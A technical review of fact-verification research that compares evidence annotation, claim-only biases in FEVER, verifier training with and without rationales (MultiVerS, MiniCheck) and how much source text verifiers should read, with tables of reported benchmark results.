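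People look much more reliable when a dataset stores several evidence sets per claim. When the researchers annotated 50 test claims, their evidence sentences scored an F1 of about 91 against whichever stored set they matched best. SciFact's second expert scored 67.4 against one colleague's marks. The tasks differ in other ways, including SciFact's requirement that the verdict match, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement over sentences comes from choosing between equally good sets.

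Other datasets merge the marks into one large set. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which contains claims made in conversations, keeps every sentence that workers marked in any round of annotation. Glockner and colleagues count a sentence as evidence if even one worker labelled it supporting or refuting. On average, only 38.8% of a sentence's annotators had done so. Merging the marks makes the evidence more complete, but a system then has to match marks that most annotators did not make.

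### Time and cost

Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on each FEVER claim, including the search for evidence. At that rate, labelling all 185,445 claims once takes about 6,000 to 9,000 hours. Of the project's 50 annotators, 25 did this labelling. Kamoi and colleagues paid each worker $0.75 to annotate a claim and all its subclaims. Each claim therefore cost $3.75 in the development and test data, which had five workers per claim, and $2.25 in the training data, which had three, not counting the earlier check of the splits. For the first version of AmbiFC, Thorne and colleagues based pay on the median time of 23 seconds per paragraph, giving each worker 14 cents per paragraph, or about $22 an hour.

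These figures do not separate the cost of marking evidence from the cost of giving verdicts, because annotators did both in the same task. The extra cost may be small for a short passage, since anyone who has read it closely enough to judge the claim has probably already noticed the relevant sentences. It is larger in specialist fields. Wadden and colleagues point out that marking sentences in scientific abstracts requires trained experts, whereas labels for whole abstracts can be nearly free. For example, if a paper's title states a finding, researchers can treat the title as a claim that the abstract supports.

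### Language models as annotators

Language models could mark evidence more cheaply than people, but few studies compare their marks directly with people's. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, a Czech and Slovak study, makes the most direct comparison. For 186 pairs of claims and texts, two people highlighted the smallest part of the text that justified the claim. Their highlights overlapped with an average word-level F1 of only 48, excluding very common words. The best two language models scored 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of human highlights, which is higher than the agreement between the two human sets.

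That result is less impressive than it sounds because it counts only cases in which the model copied its evidence exactly from the text, which the least reliable model failed to do in 61.8% of cases. The excluded cases may also have been harder. All the models agreed more with one set of human highlights than with the other. The annotators made the two sets with different software, which may have affected how much text they selected.

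*RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, avoided copying errors by numbering the sentences and having several models return only the numbers. Agreement among the models ranged from substantial to almost perfect. Some of the remaining differences arose because a paper contained several valid passages and some models chose only a few. However, agreement among models doesn't show that people would choose the same sentences.

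Another test is whether classifiers perform as well with a model's chosen sentences as with human-chosen ones. In *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked 1,444 citations in information science against the full text of the cited papers. Their kappa on the verdict was 0.748, and they marked an average of 7.27 sentences per claim. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each claim to keep only what the cited paper should support, and chose up to ten sentences as evidence. Classifiers performed statistically the same with these sentences as with the experts' sentences. This test is fairer than exact overlap when several sets of sentences are equally valid. But it doesn't show that the model can find minimal evidence, because the limit of ten leaves room for irrelevant sentences.

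Agreement is much higher when someone else has already chosen the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people judged whether quotes supported clinical claims made by language models. Their kappa was 0.853 on 70 cases, and a model judge reached 0.858 with one of them and 0.810 with the other. In *CAAFC* (2026), annotators chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence. The kappa between the human majority and a group of language models was 0.979, but this comparison used the labels on which the models all agreed, which probably favours easy cases.

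Both tasks have only a few possible answers, while marking sentences in a document has many. It might therefore be cheaper to build sentence-level datasets by having models propose evidence and people judge whether it is sufficient. People would still need to search the source for evidence the models missed.

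## Training verifiers with and without evidence pointers

Marking evidence pointers takes annotators time, and a model can learn to give verdicts without them. The extra work might still be worthwhile if pointers taught a verifier to base its verdicts on the source, but they don't seem to do this automatically. FEVER has a pointer for every Supported and Refuted claim, yet a model can do fairly well on it without reading any evidence.

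### Verdicts from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a language model pretrained partly on Wikipedia, to label FEVER claims from their text alone. It labeled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same verdict. Nie and colleagues' system, the leading entry in the first FEVER competition, used evidence and scored only about 8 points higher.

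Claim-only models can get much of their signal from how the claims are worded. FEVER's annotators made many false claims by negating true ones, and 83% of the training claims that contain "did not" are Refuted. In the development data, the share is 90% for "did not" and 97% for "refused to". Thorne and colleagues had found in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the final interface discouraged the word by highlighting alterations that contained it. General knowledge seems to matter less. When Schuster and colleagues gave another claim-only model random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

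In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.50% on FEVER from claims alone and 88.93% from claims with their evidence sentences. But this gain of 27 points doesn't show whether the model would change its verdict on a claim if the evidence changed.

Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim alone gives no clue to the verdict. They took 239 claims with their evidence sentences and wrote a second pair for each, with the same verdict but a contrary fact. For example, one original claim and its evidence both describe the actor Tim Roth as English, and the new pair describes him as American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two Refuted examples. Every claim appears once as Supported and once as Refuted, so a claim-only model scores 50%. Three classifiers trained on FEVER with evidence got 81% to 86% of the ordinary Supported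 and Refuted claims right, but only 56% to 59% on the new test.

The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight in training to examples that break the pattern, such as Supported claims containing "did not". BERT's score rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new test but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary claims. FEVER rarely pairs the same claim with different evidence, and reweighting cannot add such pairs.

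A verifier should change its verdict when the Wikipedia page it relies on changes. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title," which was correct until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that alter a fact, along with synthetic revisions. It pairs claims with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one that supports the claim and one that does not. A model that ignores the evidence, or misses the small difference between the two pieces, gives the same verdict for both and gets at least one wrong.

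Contrasts like these are much easier to build from sentences than from documents. Once an annotator has marked the sentence that decides a claim, a writer can reverse the verdict by changing that sentence. With only a document-level label, the writer would first have to find everything in the document that bears on the claim. FEVER's pointers made the shortcut easy to measure, though they did not prevent it.

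### Swapping the evidence under a fixed claim

In June 2026, Ananthula and Kumarappan ran a similar test, reported in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 50,000 FEVER examples, each with evidence text, a claim and a label. The model learned to generate the label, while an auxiliary single-layer classifier learned to predict it from the average of the model's internal states over one stretch of the input. In the evidence-only setting, that stretch is the evidence text. The researchers then kept each claim but replaced its evidence. The classifier predicted the label that went with the new evidence about 46% of the time, the original label about 23% of the time, and the third label in the remaining cases.

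The 46% applies to the auxiliary classifier, not to the generated label, which is the verdict a user would see. On ordinary examples, the classifier was right only about 44% of the time, against about 81% for the generated labels. The order of the input is probably one reason. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if the evidence comes first, as the paper describes, the states over the evidence contain nothing about the claim, and a classifier that reads only those states has to guess the verdict.

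In the settings that include the claim, which are closer to a working verifier, the classifier was right on about 84% of ordinary examples. After a swap, it kept the original label in about 45% of cases and followed the new evidence in about 34%. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that models trained on FEVER rely on the claim. But the result is fragile. When the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, the classifier that read the whole input followed the new evidence 98% of the time.

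### Claims with no evidence to train on

A verifier learns from claims paired with text, but FEVER's annotators recorded no sentences for NEI claims. Thorne and colleagues tried two methods to fill the gap, taking either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their search system ranked closest to the claim.

They trained two models with each method: an attention model, which compares the words of the claim with those of the evidence, and a simpler network that uses word counts. They tested each model first on the sentences annotators had marked, then in the full pipeline, where the system has to find its own evidence. The table gives accuracy on the development data.

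| Model | Text paired with NEI claims | Marked sentences | Pipeline, verdict only | Pipeline, evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Attention model | Nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Word-count network | Random sentence | 73.81% | 40.63% | 19.42% |
| Word-count network | Nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 19.04% |

The ranking reversed for the attention model, with random sentences scoring 7 points higher on marked evidence but 9 points lower in the pipeline. Random sentences are usually unrelated to the claim, so a model can identify NEI claims from off-topic text alone. In the pipeline, NEI claims are paired with whatever the search returned, which is often related to the claim but does not settle it. Thorne and colleagues found that the model trained on random sentences tended to label such claims Supported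 or Refuted.

The last two columns show the same fault. Both versions of the attention model received the same retrieved sentences, and NEI verdicts need no evidence. So whenever the model gave a correct verdict but failed the evidence requirement, it had answered Supported or Refuted without a complete evidence set among those sentences. This happened for 26.8% of all claims in the version with random sentences and 19.5% in the version with nearest-page sentences. The simpler network shows no real reversal, since its two versions scored within half a point of each other.

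Labels on particular documents avoid much of this. In SciFact, an NEI label applies to a cited abstract that annotators judged to contain no evidence for the claim. HealthVer, a dataset of claims about COVID-19, also includes candidate abstracts that turned out to be insufficient. Both datasets therefore provide relevant text that doesn't settle the claim, so nobody has to invent it for training. Wadden and colleagues still added 20 negative abstracts per claim when they trained on SciFact, because their system also had to reject irrelevant search results.

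### Learning from both kinds of label

Many verifiers for scientific claims first select the rationale sentences and then judge the claim from them. This design needs marked rationales for every training example, and the selected sentences may leave out something the verdict depends on. One HealthVer claim, for example, is that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The abstract's key sentence reports no evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen, but only the rest of the abstract shows that this is about COVID-19 patients.

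Wadden and colleagues designed MultiVerS to judge from the whole abstract and to learn from examples with or without rationales. It works as follows:

1. A single encoder reads the claim, the abstract's title and all its sentences together, with a marker after each sentence. The encoder, Longformer, accepts more than the 512 tokens that BERT-type models can read. About 27% of SciFact's claim–abstract pairs exceed that limit.
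2. One classifier uses the marker after each sentence to predict whether the sentence is a rationale. Another uses a marker at the start of the input, which draws on the entire text, to predict the verdict.
3. Training minimises L = L_label + λ L_rationale. The first term is the penalty for a wrong verdict, the second is the penalty for choosing the wrong sentences, and λ sets the weight of the second. If an example has only a document-level label, λ is 0 and the example trains the verdict alone.
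4. In use, the model chooses its verdict first. If the verdict is NEI, it returns no rationales. Otherwise it returns every sentence to which it gives a probability above 0.5, or the single best sentence if none reaches that.

Setting λ to 0 let Wadden and colleagues train on claims without rationales, which are easier to collect in large numbers. They pretrained the model on 130,644 FEVER claims and 7,395 claims derived from clinical-trial reports, all with rationales, and on 58,370 titles of biomedical papers without rationales, which they treated as claims about the papers' own abstracts. They then trained it on none of the target dataset's claims (zero-shot), 45 of them, or all of them.

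For comparison, the researchers built a select-then-judge pipeline from two copies of the same encoder. It couldn't use the paper titles without rationales, so they gave it the sentences most similar to each title as rationales. On the three datasets with marked rationales, this heuristic's top choice was correct only 43% to 49% of the time. They also tested a hybrid that trains like MultiVerS but judges from the selected sentences alone. The scores below are abstract F1, which measures how well a system identifies the abstracts that support or refute each claim.

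| Dataset | Target claims used in training | MultiVerS | Pipeline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | None | 46.7 | 22.5 | 28.3 |
| SciFact | 45 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| SciFact | All | 72.5 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| HealthVer | None | 30.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| HealthVer | All | 77.6 | 78.4 | 70.6 |
| COVIDFact | None | 47.2 | 19.0 | 26.7 |
| COVIDFact | All | 77.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

MultiVerS scored far higher than the pipeline when it had no training data from the target dataset, with 46.7 against 22.5 on SciFact. With all of SciFact's roughly 1,100 training claims, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, and the pipeline scored slightly higher on HealthVer and COVIDFact.

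Part of the zero-shot gap comes from the invented rationales. Like the pipeline, the hybrid judges from selected sentences, but it never trained on invented rationales, and it did better than the pipeline on all three datasets. Wadden and colleagues conclude that training on these noisy rationales is worse than training on none. The comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because the hybrid also learned its verdicts from whole abstracts.

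The pretraining data mattered at least as much. MultiVerS scored only 23.9 on SciFact in the zero-shot setting when pretrained on FEVER alone. Adding about 66,000 automatically labelled scientific claims, most of them without rationales, doubled its score. The benefit shrank once a few annotated claims were available. With 45 SciFact claims, the model scored 63.3 with the scientific data and 54.5 without it, and on COVIDFact the version pretrained only on FEVER did better (74.4 against 69.7).

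The fully supervised rows compare using rationales as the only text the judge reads with using them as a second task for a model that reads everything. Because every version trains on rationales, these rows can't show how much rationales help.

### Evidence sentences that depend on context

The pipeline does surprisingly well with full training, given that many SciFact rationales do not justify their verdicts without the rest of the abstract. To investigate this, Wadden and colleagues scored each approach separately on the 46 re-examined test cases with context-dependent rationales and the 82 with self-contained ones. The table shows abstract F1 when the systems are given the correct abstracts.

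| Approach | Self-contained (82) | Context-dependent (46) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS | 84.5 | 72.7 | 14.0% |
| Pipeline | 90.7 | 70.0 | 22.8% |
| Hybrid | 68.7 | 23.1 | 66.4% |

The hybrid's collapse is the most informative result. It gave the expected Supported or Refuted verdict in only 6 of the 46 cases. It had learned from whole abstracts what sufficient evidence looks like, and when given a context-dependent sentence alone, it usually predicted NEI, which was often the right answer for that input. The pipeline also received only the selected sentences, yet it gave the expected verdict in 28 of the 46 cases, the same number as MultiVerS.

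Wadden and colleagues attribute this to training data that rewarded the pipeline for answering from insufficient evidence. For instance, a model trained on the SciFact sentence "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses" without the surrounding abstract learns to accept it as support for a claim about intravenous drugs, which the sentence never mentions. The model takes the missing detail from the claim, as in the FEVER shortcut. SciFact's verdict scores don't reveal this error because the full abstract does support the claim. But the model would also accept the sentence if it came from an abstract about some other kind of error.

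The pipeline did best of the three on the self-contained cases, 6 points ahead of MultiVerS. With only 82 cases the lead is uncertain, but it suggests that short, complete evidence makes good input for a judge, and that the problem is incomplete pointers more than pointers in general. Wadden and colleagues report that their two expert annotators often chose different sentences, which is another reason not to base the verdict on selected sentences alone.

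### Training on machine-written examples

*MiniCheck* goes further than MultiVerS and gives the model no evidence pointers. Each training example is a document, a claim and a label of supported or unsupported. The trained model returns a score between 0 and 1, which is converted to a yes or no using a threshold of 0.5. However, the process that produced the examples closely tracked which sentences contained which facts.

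The researchers generate examples in two ways. The first starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, which serves as a supported example. To create an unsupported example, the researchers leave out one sentence of a pair and have GPT-4 write the document again. They keep the result only if a separate GPT-4 check finds that the remaining material no longer supports the fact.

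In the second method, the researchers cut a real document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a one-sentence claim. The researchers then delete the sentences of that part one at a time and automatically check which facts in the claim still follow from the rest. This is the same procedure as the test for minimal sufficient evidence, but here it produces training examples instead of marked sentences. They also check each claim against the other two parts, which may support it less directly.

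These examples address both FEVER problems. The same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, which may differ by a single sentence, so the claim alone is a poor predictor of the label. The documents that don't support the claim are also on topic, unlike the random sentences that Thorne and colleagues tried.

MiniCheck's best model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples, plus 21,000 from ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims mostly generated by language models, its average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, which cost more than 400 times as much to run. Without the synthetic data, the score fell to 59.9%. Much of that drop came from poor calibration, since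 tuning the yes/no threshold for each dataset gave scores of 75.1% with the synthetic data and 69.1% without it.

How the training examples were built made a large difference. The researchers also tried two simpler methods, asking GPT-4 directly for documents that support or do not support a claim and inserting errors into summaries. Models trained on these examples did poorly on the held-out examples that required combining sentences, and one did worse than chance. When three of the researchers labelled 80 examples from the careful method by hand, the automatic labels matched their agreed answers only about 79% of the time.

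MiniCheck cannot show where an error lies, which its developers list as a limitation. They suggest splitting a claim into facts and checking each one, but this lowered their best model's average by 1.4 points.

Newer models have since outperformed MiniCheck, although several use the same approach. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger model trained on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B, as the best on the benchmark at the time. It attributes the model's lead over much bigger models to its developers' data curation. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck-7B at 77.4%, close to Qwen3-32B (77.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%).

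*GauntletScore* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the benchmark's top five places belonged to models from Type-Safe (Jev), Cloudflare (Clef), Perplexity (Decider), Liquid AI (d1-ultra) and Bespoke Labs (Nimble). It also describes a test on 495 of the benchmark's claims in which a decision model passed a claim to a frontier model only when unsure. The two models were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors, and combining them changed the cost more than the accuracy.

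The recipe also adapts well to new subjects, as MultiVerS did. *FISCAL* (2025) trained MiniCheck-7B further on synthetic pairs of financial claims and documents. The model's F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.5 on FinDVer and from 53.1 to 60.7 on Fin-Fact, two outside financial benchmarks. Most of the gain came from recall, so the original model had been missing supported claims in an unfamiliar field.

Other groups are trying to restore some of the explanation that MiniCheck leaves out. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before the verdict. It uses only examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, which excluded about 21% of the original data and probably many of the harder cases. *InFi-Check* trains models of about eight billion parameters on claims with their grounding sentences. It tests fine-grained judgments on only one outside benchmark,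 FRANK, because the others have only yes/no labels. Finding the right sentence doesn't raise a verifier's score on those benchmarks, and LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard also ranks verifiers only by their verdicts.

### When pointers are worth their price

How much sentence-level evidence a verifier needs in training depends on whether it must show its evidence or only give a verdict. Training MultiVerS on 45 SciFact claims raised its abstract F1 from 46.7 to 63.3, and adding the other thousand or so raised it only 9 more points. Its sentence F1, which also requires the right rationales, rose from 27.8 to 45.3 with the first 45 claims and to 67.2 with the rest. These results come from one model on short abstracts, and each claim came with both a verdict and rationales, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, a project that needs only verdicts would probably do better to mark evidence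 for a small sample and spend the rest of its budget on document-level labels from its own field. A system that has to show its evidence needs many more marked sentences.

Pointers are also useful for making contrasting examples. Schuster and colleagues' 239 pairs were enough to reveal a weakness that FEVER's own development data had hidden, and FEVER's pointers had already identified the sentences to rewrite. MiniCheck suggests that a language model can now do much of this work, though about a fifth of the examples get wrong labels. In a specialist field where GPT-4's judgment is less reliable, a modest set of contrasting examples written by experts may be the better choice.

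How annotators mark evidence sentences matters as much as how many they mark. If the verifier sees only the marked sentences, each set must include the context that makes it sufficient, and annotators should also mark related sentences that fail to settle NEI claims. If the verifier reads the whole document, SciFact's looser rationales are good enough. Guessed rationales are a poor choice in either case, because the similarity heuristic was wrong more than half the time and MultiVerS did better with λ set to 0, which leaves them out.

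## How much source text a verifier should read

A verifier that reads the whole document has all the context it could need, but it must find the evidence among irrelevant sentences. Researchers can measure this trade-off by keeping the claims and verdicts fixed and varying the source text. Early experiments favoured short evidence, partly because their models were trained on short texts.

### Marked sentences and whole pages in FEVER

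Thorne and colleagues tested their entailment models on the sentences that annotators had marked, then on the full pages those sentences came from. The accuracy of the better model, which used attention, fell from 80.82% to 63.68% when it was trained with nearest-page sentences for NotEnoughInfo claims, and from 88.00% to 69.05% when it was trained with random ones. The simpler word-count network lost 8 points with one kind of training and less than half a point with the other.

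Reading full pages also lowered accuracy when the system had to find its own evidence. When the researchers removed the sentence-selection step, the attention model read all five retrieved pages instead of five sentences, and its verdict accuracy fell from 52.09% to 41.57%. This happened even though the full pages contained a complete evidence set more often than the selected sentences did.

The models had trained on claims paired with sentences, and a full page is both longer and a different kind of input, so these results don't show that long text is harder in itself.

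### Scoring every pair of sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found the same mismatch in *SUMMAC* when they checked machine-written summaries against news articles. They used entailment models trained on datasets such as MNLI, which labels pairs of short texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. When a model trained only on MNLI read the whole article and summary at once, its balanced accuracy over six datasets was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

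Their method lets the model work on pairs of sentences, as it did in training:

1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. Have the model score how strongly each document sentence entails each summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest score.
4. Average these highest scores to get a score for the summary.

If Eᵢⱼ is the score for document sentence i and summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

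score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

For the example above, the scores are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary scores 0.67, and would score 0.985 without its third sentence. The table also shows which sentence lacks support, unlike a single score for the whole text. In long summaries, though, averaging can hide an unsupported sentence. If one sentence in ten were unsupported and the other nine scored 0.98, the summary would still score near 0.9.

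Laban and colleagues also built a version that uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It sorts the scores into 50 bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer. They tested both versions with text units of different sizes. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent. The trained layer cannot be used when the document is a single block.

| Document unit | Summary unit | MNLI, highest score | MNLI, trained layer | MNLI and VitaminC, highest score | MNLI and VitaminC, trained layer |
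|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole document | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| One sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| One sentence | Whole summary | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

The model trained on MNLI alone rose from 56.4% to 73.5%. About two points of that gain came from the trained layer, since the simpler scoring method reached 71.2% with the same units. Blocks of two sentences did slightly better than single sentences. Splitting the document into smaller units than the summary worked badly, because one document sentence rarely supports a summary of several sentences.

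The model that had also trained on VitaminC gained little from the splitting. With the simpler scoring, it scored highest (73.1%) when it compared each summary sentence with the whole document, a point better than with single document sentences. VitaminC's pairs of nearly identical evidence may have trained it to pick out the detail that decides a claim. Much of the advantage of short text in this experiment therefore came from a weakness in one model's training.

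### Claims that draw on several sentences

Keeping only the best-matching sentence fails when a claim needs two sentences together, as the Rodney King claim does. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) estimates how common this is in summaries by matching summary sentences to source sentences by the words they share. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of these, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences. In government reports and chemistry papers, most were spread over 15 or more. Shared words are only a rough sign of where content came from, but the distances suggest that a verifier reading a single paragraph would often miss evidence too.

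One summary sentence in their data states that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the legal challenge in one sentence and the strike in others. It puts the number of passengers affected by the strike at about 100,000, but its only figure for cancelled flights, more than 60, is for a separate dispute with cabin crew. No single article sentence scored highly against the whole summary sentence. When the researchers split the summary sentence into two shorter statements, the article's sentence on the legal challenge scored 7.81 against the matching statement, compared with 0.37 against the unsplit sentence (scores are rescaled for readability).

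Their method, InFusE, chooses a different amount of source text for each summary sentence:

1. Score every document sentence against the summary sentence. Then swap the two texts, score them again and add the scores. The swap helps to find document sentences that support only part of the summary sentence.
2. Rank the document sentences by the combined score.
3. Give the entailment model the top sentence, then the top two together, and so on.
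4. After each addition, check the probability of "neutral," the label for a text that neither supports nor contradicts the statement. Stop when it no longer falls, and use the entailment score from just before that step.

A falling neutral probability means that the added text is helping to determine whether the claim is supported or refuted. The method resembles Li and colleagues' search for minimal evidence groups, but it takes much less computation because it adds sentences in a fixed order instead of trying every combination. However, it can stop too early if the next sentence contributes nothing but the one after it would have completed the evidence.

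Zhang and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing the source text, using an entailment model trained on MNLI and VitaminC. The results are areas under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) multiplied by 100, or the percent chance that the model scores a faithful summary higher than an unfaithful one. Random scoring gives 50.

| Source text given to the model | CNN/DailyMail news | XSum news | arXiv papers | Average of seven collections |
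|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 64.4 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| Best single sentence (Laban and colleagues' method) | 74.5 | 70.3 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Fixed number of top sentences | 75.8 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| InFusE | 76.2 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 65.8 |
| InFusE with split summary sentences | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 66.1 |

The gain over single sentences is only about two points on average. All the methods did badly on meeting transcripts and on news drawn from several articles, where none scored above 54. On XSum, where articles are short and summaries heavily reworded, checking against the whole document worked better than checking against the best single sentence.

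The whole-document method was also at a disadvantage because it split documents that were too long for the model into chunks and averaged the chunks' scores. If one chunk out of five contains the evidence and scores 0.95 while the others score 0.02, the average is about 0.21, and a supported sentence looks unsupported.

Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, also used chunks but kept the highest score instead of the average. They tested this method, SCALE, on summaries of 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens. A single line of a script often means little without the lines around it. With the model and summaries held fixed, SCALE's ROC-AUC rose steeply as chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens. With 512-token chunks, the larger version of SCALE scored 76.1, against 50.9 for Laban and colleagues' trained version, although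 SCALE also used a different entailment model.

Large chunks also made the evidence easier to locate. SCALE splits the script in two, keeps the half that better supports the summary sentence, and repeats this until one line is left. Its largest version found a relevant line 47% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that scored lines one by one. How much text a verifier reads at once is therefore a separate choice from how precisely it points to evidence.

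### Evidence for each part of a claim

Checking an answer claim by claim is slow because each claim needs its own evidence. VeriScore splits a response into claims and runs a web search for each one. A typical response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, and checking them takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls to models and search engines. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) searched with each sentence of the response instead. They pooled the results, about 4,000 tokens, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. This was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore.

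Accuracy here is the share of VeriScore's claims that the model extracted and gave the same verdict. After training on evidence that VeriScore had collected claim by claim, the model scored 63.0% with that kind of evidence and 50.8% with evidence collected sentence by sentence. Most of the loss came from claims the model failed to extract, which rose from 15.1% to 27.7%, while the share with a different verdict hardly changed (21.3% and 20.8%). Further training on a mixture of both kinds of evidence raised the scores to 71.6% and 66%, closing more than half the gap.

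Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, partly because the test set for sentence-level evidence left out some of the data. The reference verdicts also came from VeriScore, which had read evidence collected by claim, so a model that judged correctly from different web pages could still be marked wrong. Only 17% of the pages found by claim also turned up in the searches by sentence. A manual review of 401 claims measured errors more directly and found that the model's verdict was wrong for 8.5% of them when it used sentence-level evidence. About three quarters of these errors were claims it wrongly accepted, often because the evidence partly matched or concerned a similar topic.

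Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested more directly whether subclaims need their own evidence. They took 399 complex claims that had circulated on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators gave each subclaim a verdict and marked the minimal set of sentences that justified it, using news articles published within two days of the event. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the full claims under three arrangements:

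- the claim with all its evidence, without subclaims;
- each subclaim followed by all the evidence for the full claim, repeated every time;
- each subclaim followed only by the sentences marked for it.

Splitting the claim improved the verdicts significantly only in the last arrangement. Repeating all the evidence did not help and often made the verdicts worse, as it did on two other datasets, MMM-Fact and COVID-Fact. This helps explain why splitting claims lowered MiniCheck's average, since checking each fact against the same document is similar to repeating all the evidence.

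The advantage of matched evidence is probably smaller in practice. People chose the sentences to justify their own verdicts, and in the main comparison the model also received those verdicts on the subclaims. The researchers also ran versions without the verdicts, but a working system would still have to find the right sentences for each subclaim. Only their own dataset had evidence marked by subclaim, so they could not test the matched arrangement on the other two. They also found that a wrong subclaim verdict did less damage when the system abstained than when it confidently chose the wrong answer.

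### Sentences rewritten to stand alone

A model can add missing context to a short passage by rewriting it. *From Articles to Premises* does this with the sentences that PolitiFact's journalists linked to sources. For example, a model might rewrite "He took office in 2019" as "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019." The model receives the full article and the claim, with instructions to add only what a reader needs to understand the sentence by itself. SciFact's context-dependent sentences could be rewritten the same way.

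To test whether rewriting makes evidence easier to reuse, the researchers put the sentences from all the articles into one search index and used each article's claim as a query. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Rewritten sentences scored up to 30% higher than the original wording. An improvement is plausible because a search engine has little to match in a sentence that refers to its subject as "he." Better retrieval doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts, however, because a verifier that already has the whole article can identify the subject from context.

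Rewriting may also add wrong details. The researchers score each rewritten sentence by how strongly it entails the original, and lower the score if it mostly repeats the original's words. But a version that adds the wrong month would still entail "He took office in 2019," and the extra words would raise its score. In a qualitative analysis, the researchers found the rewritten sentences faithful to the sources. A dataset that uses such sentences should still keep a pointer to the original, as this one does, so readers can check what the model added.

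### Whether stronger models still need short evidence

Models with long context windows can read a whole paper without splitting it into chunks, but they still have to find the evidence. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, averaging 24 pages each. The task is answering questions from page images rather than verifying claims, but the design isolates the amount of source text because each model answered the same questions from the whole paper, from the pages with the evidence, and from crops showing only the evidence.

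Annotators marked the possible regions before anyone wrote a question, so that they would not draw a region's borders to fit an answer. Each region is the smallest part of the page that makes sense by itself, such as a chart with its caption. The figures below give accuracy in percent, judged by majority vote of five language models. The majority vote agreed with human judges on 92% of 200 sampled answers.

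| Model | Whole paper | Evidence pages | Evidence crops | Gain from whole paper to crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36.2 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0 | 68.5 | 74.3 | 30.3 |
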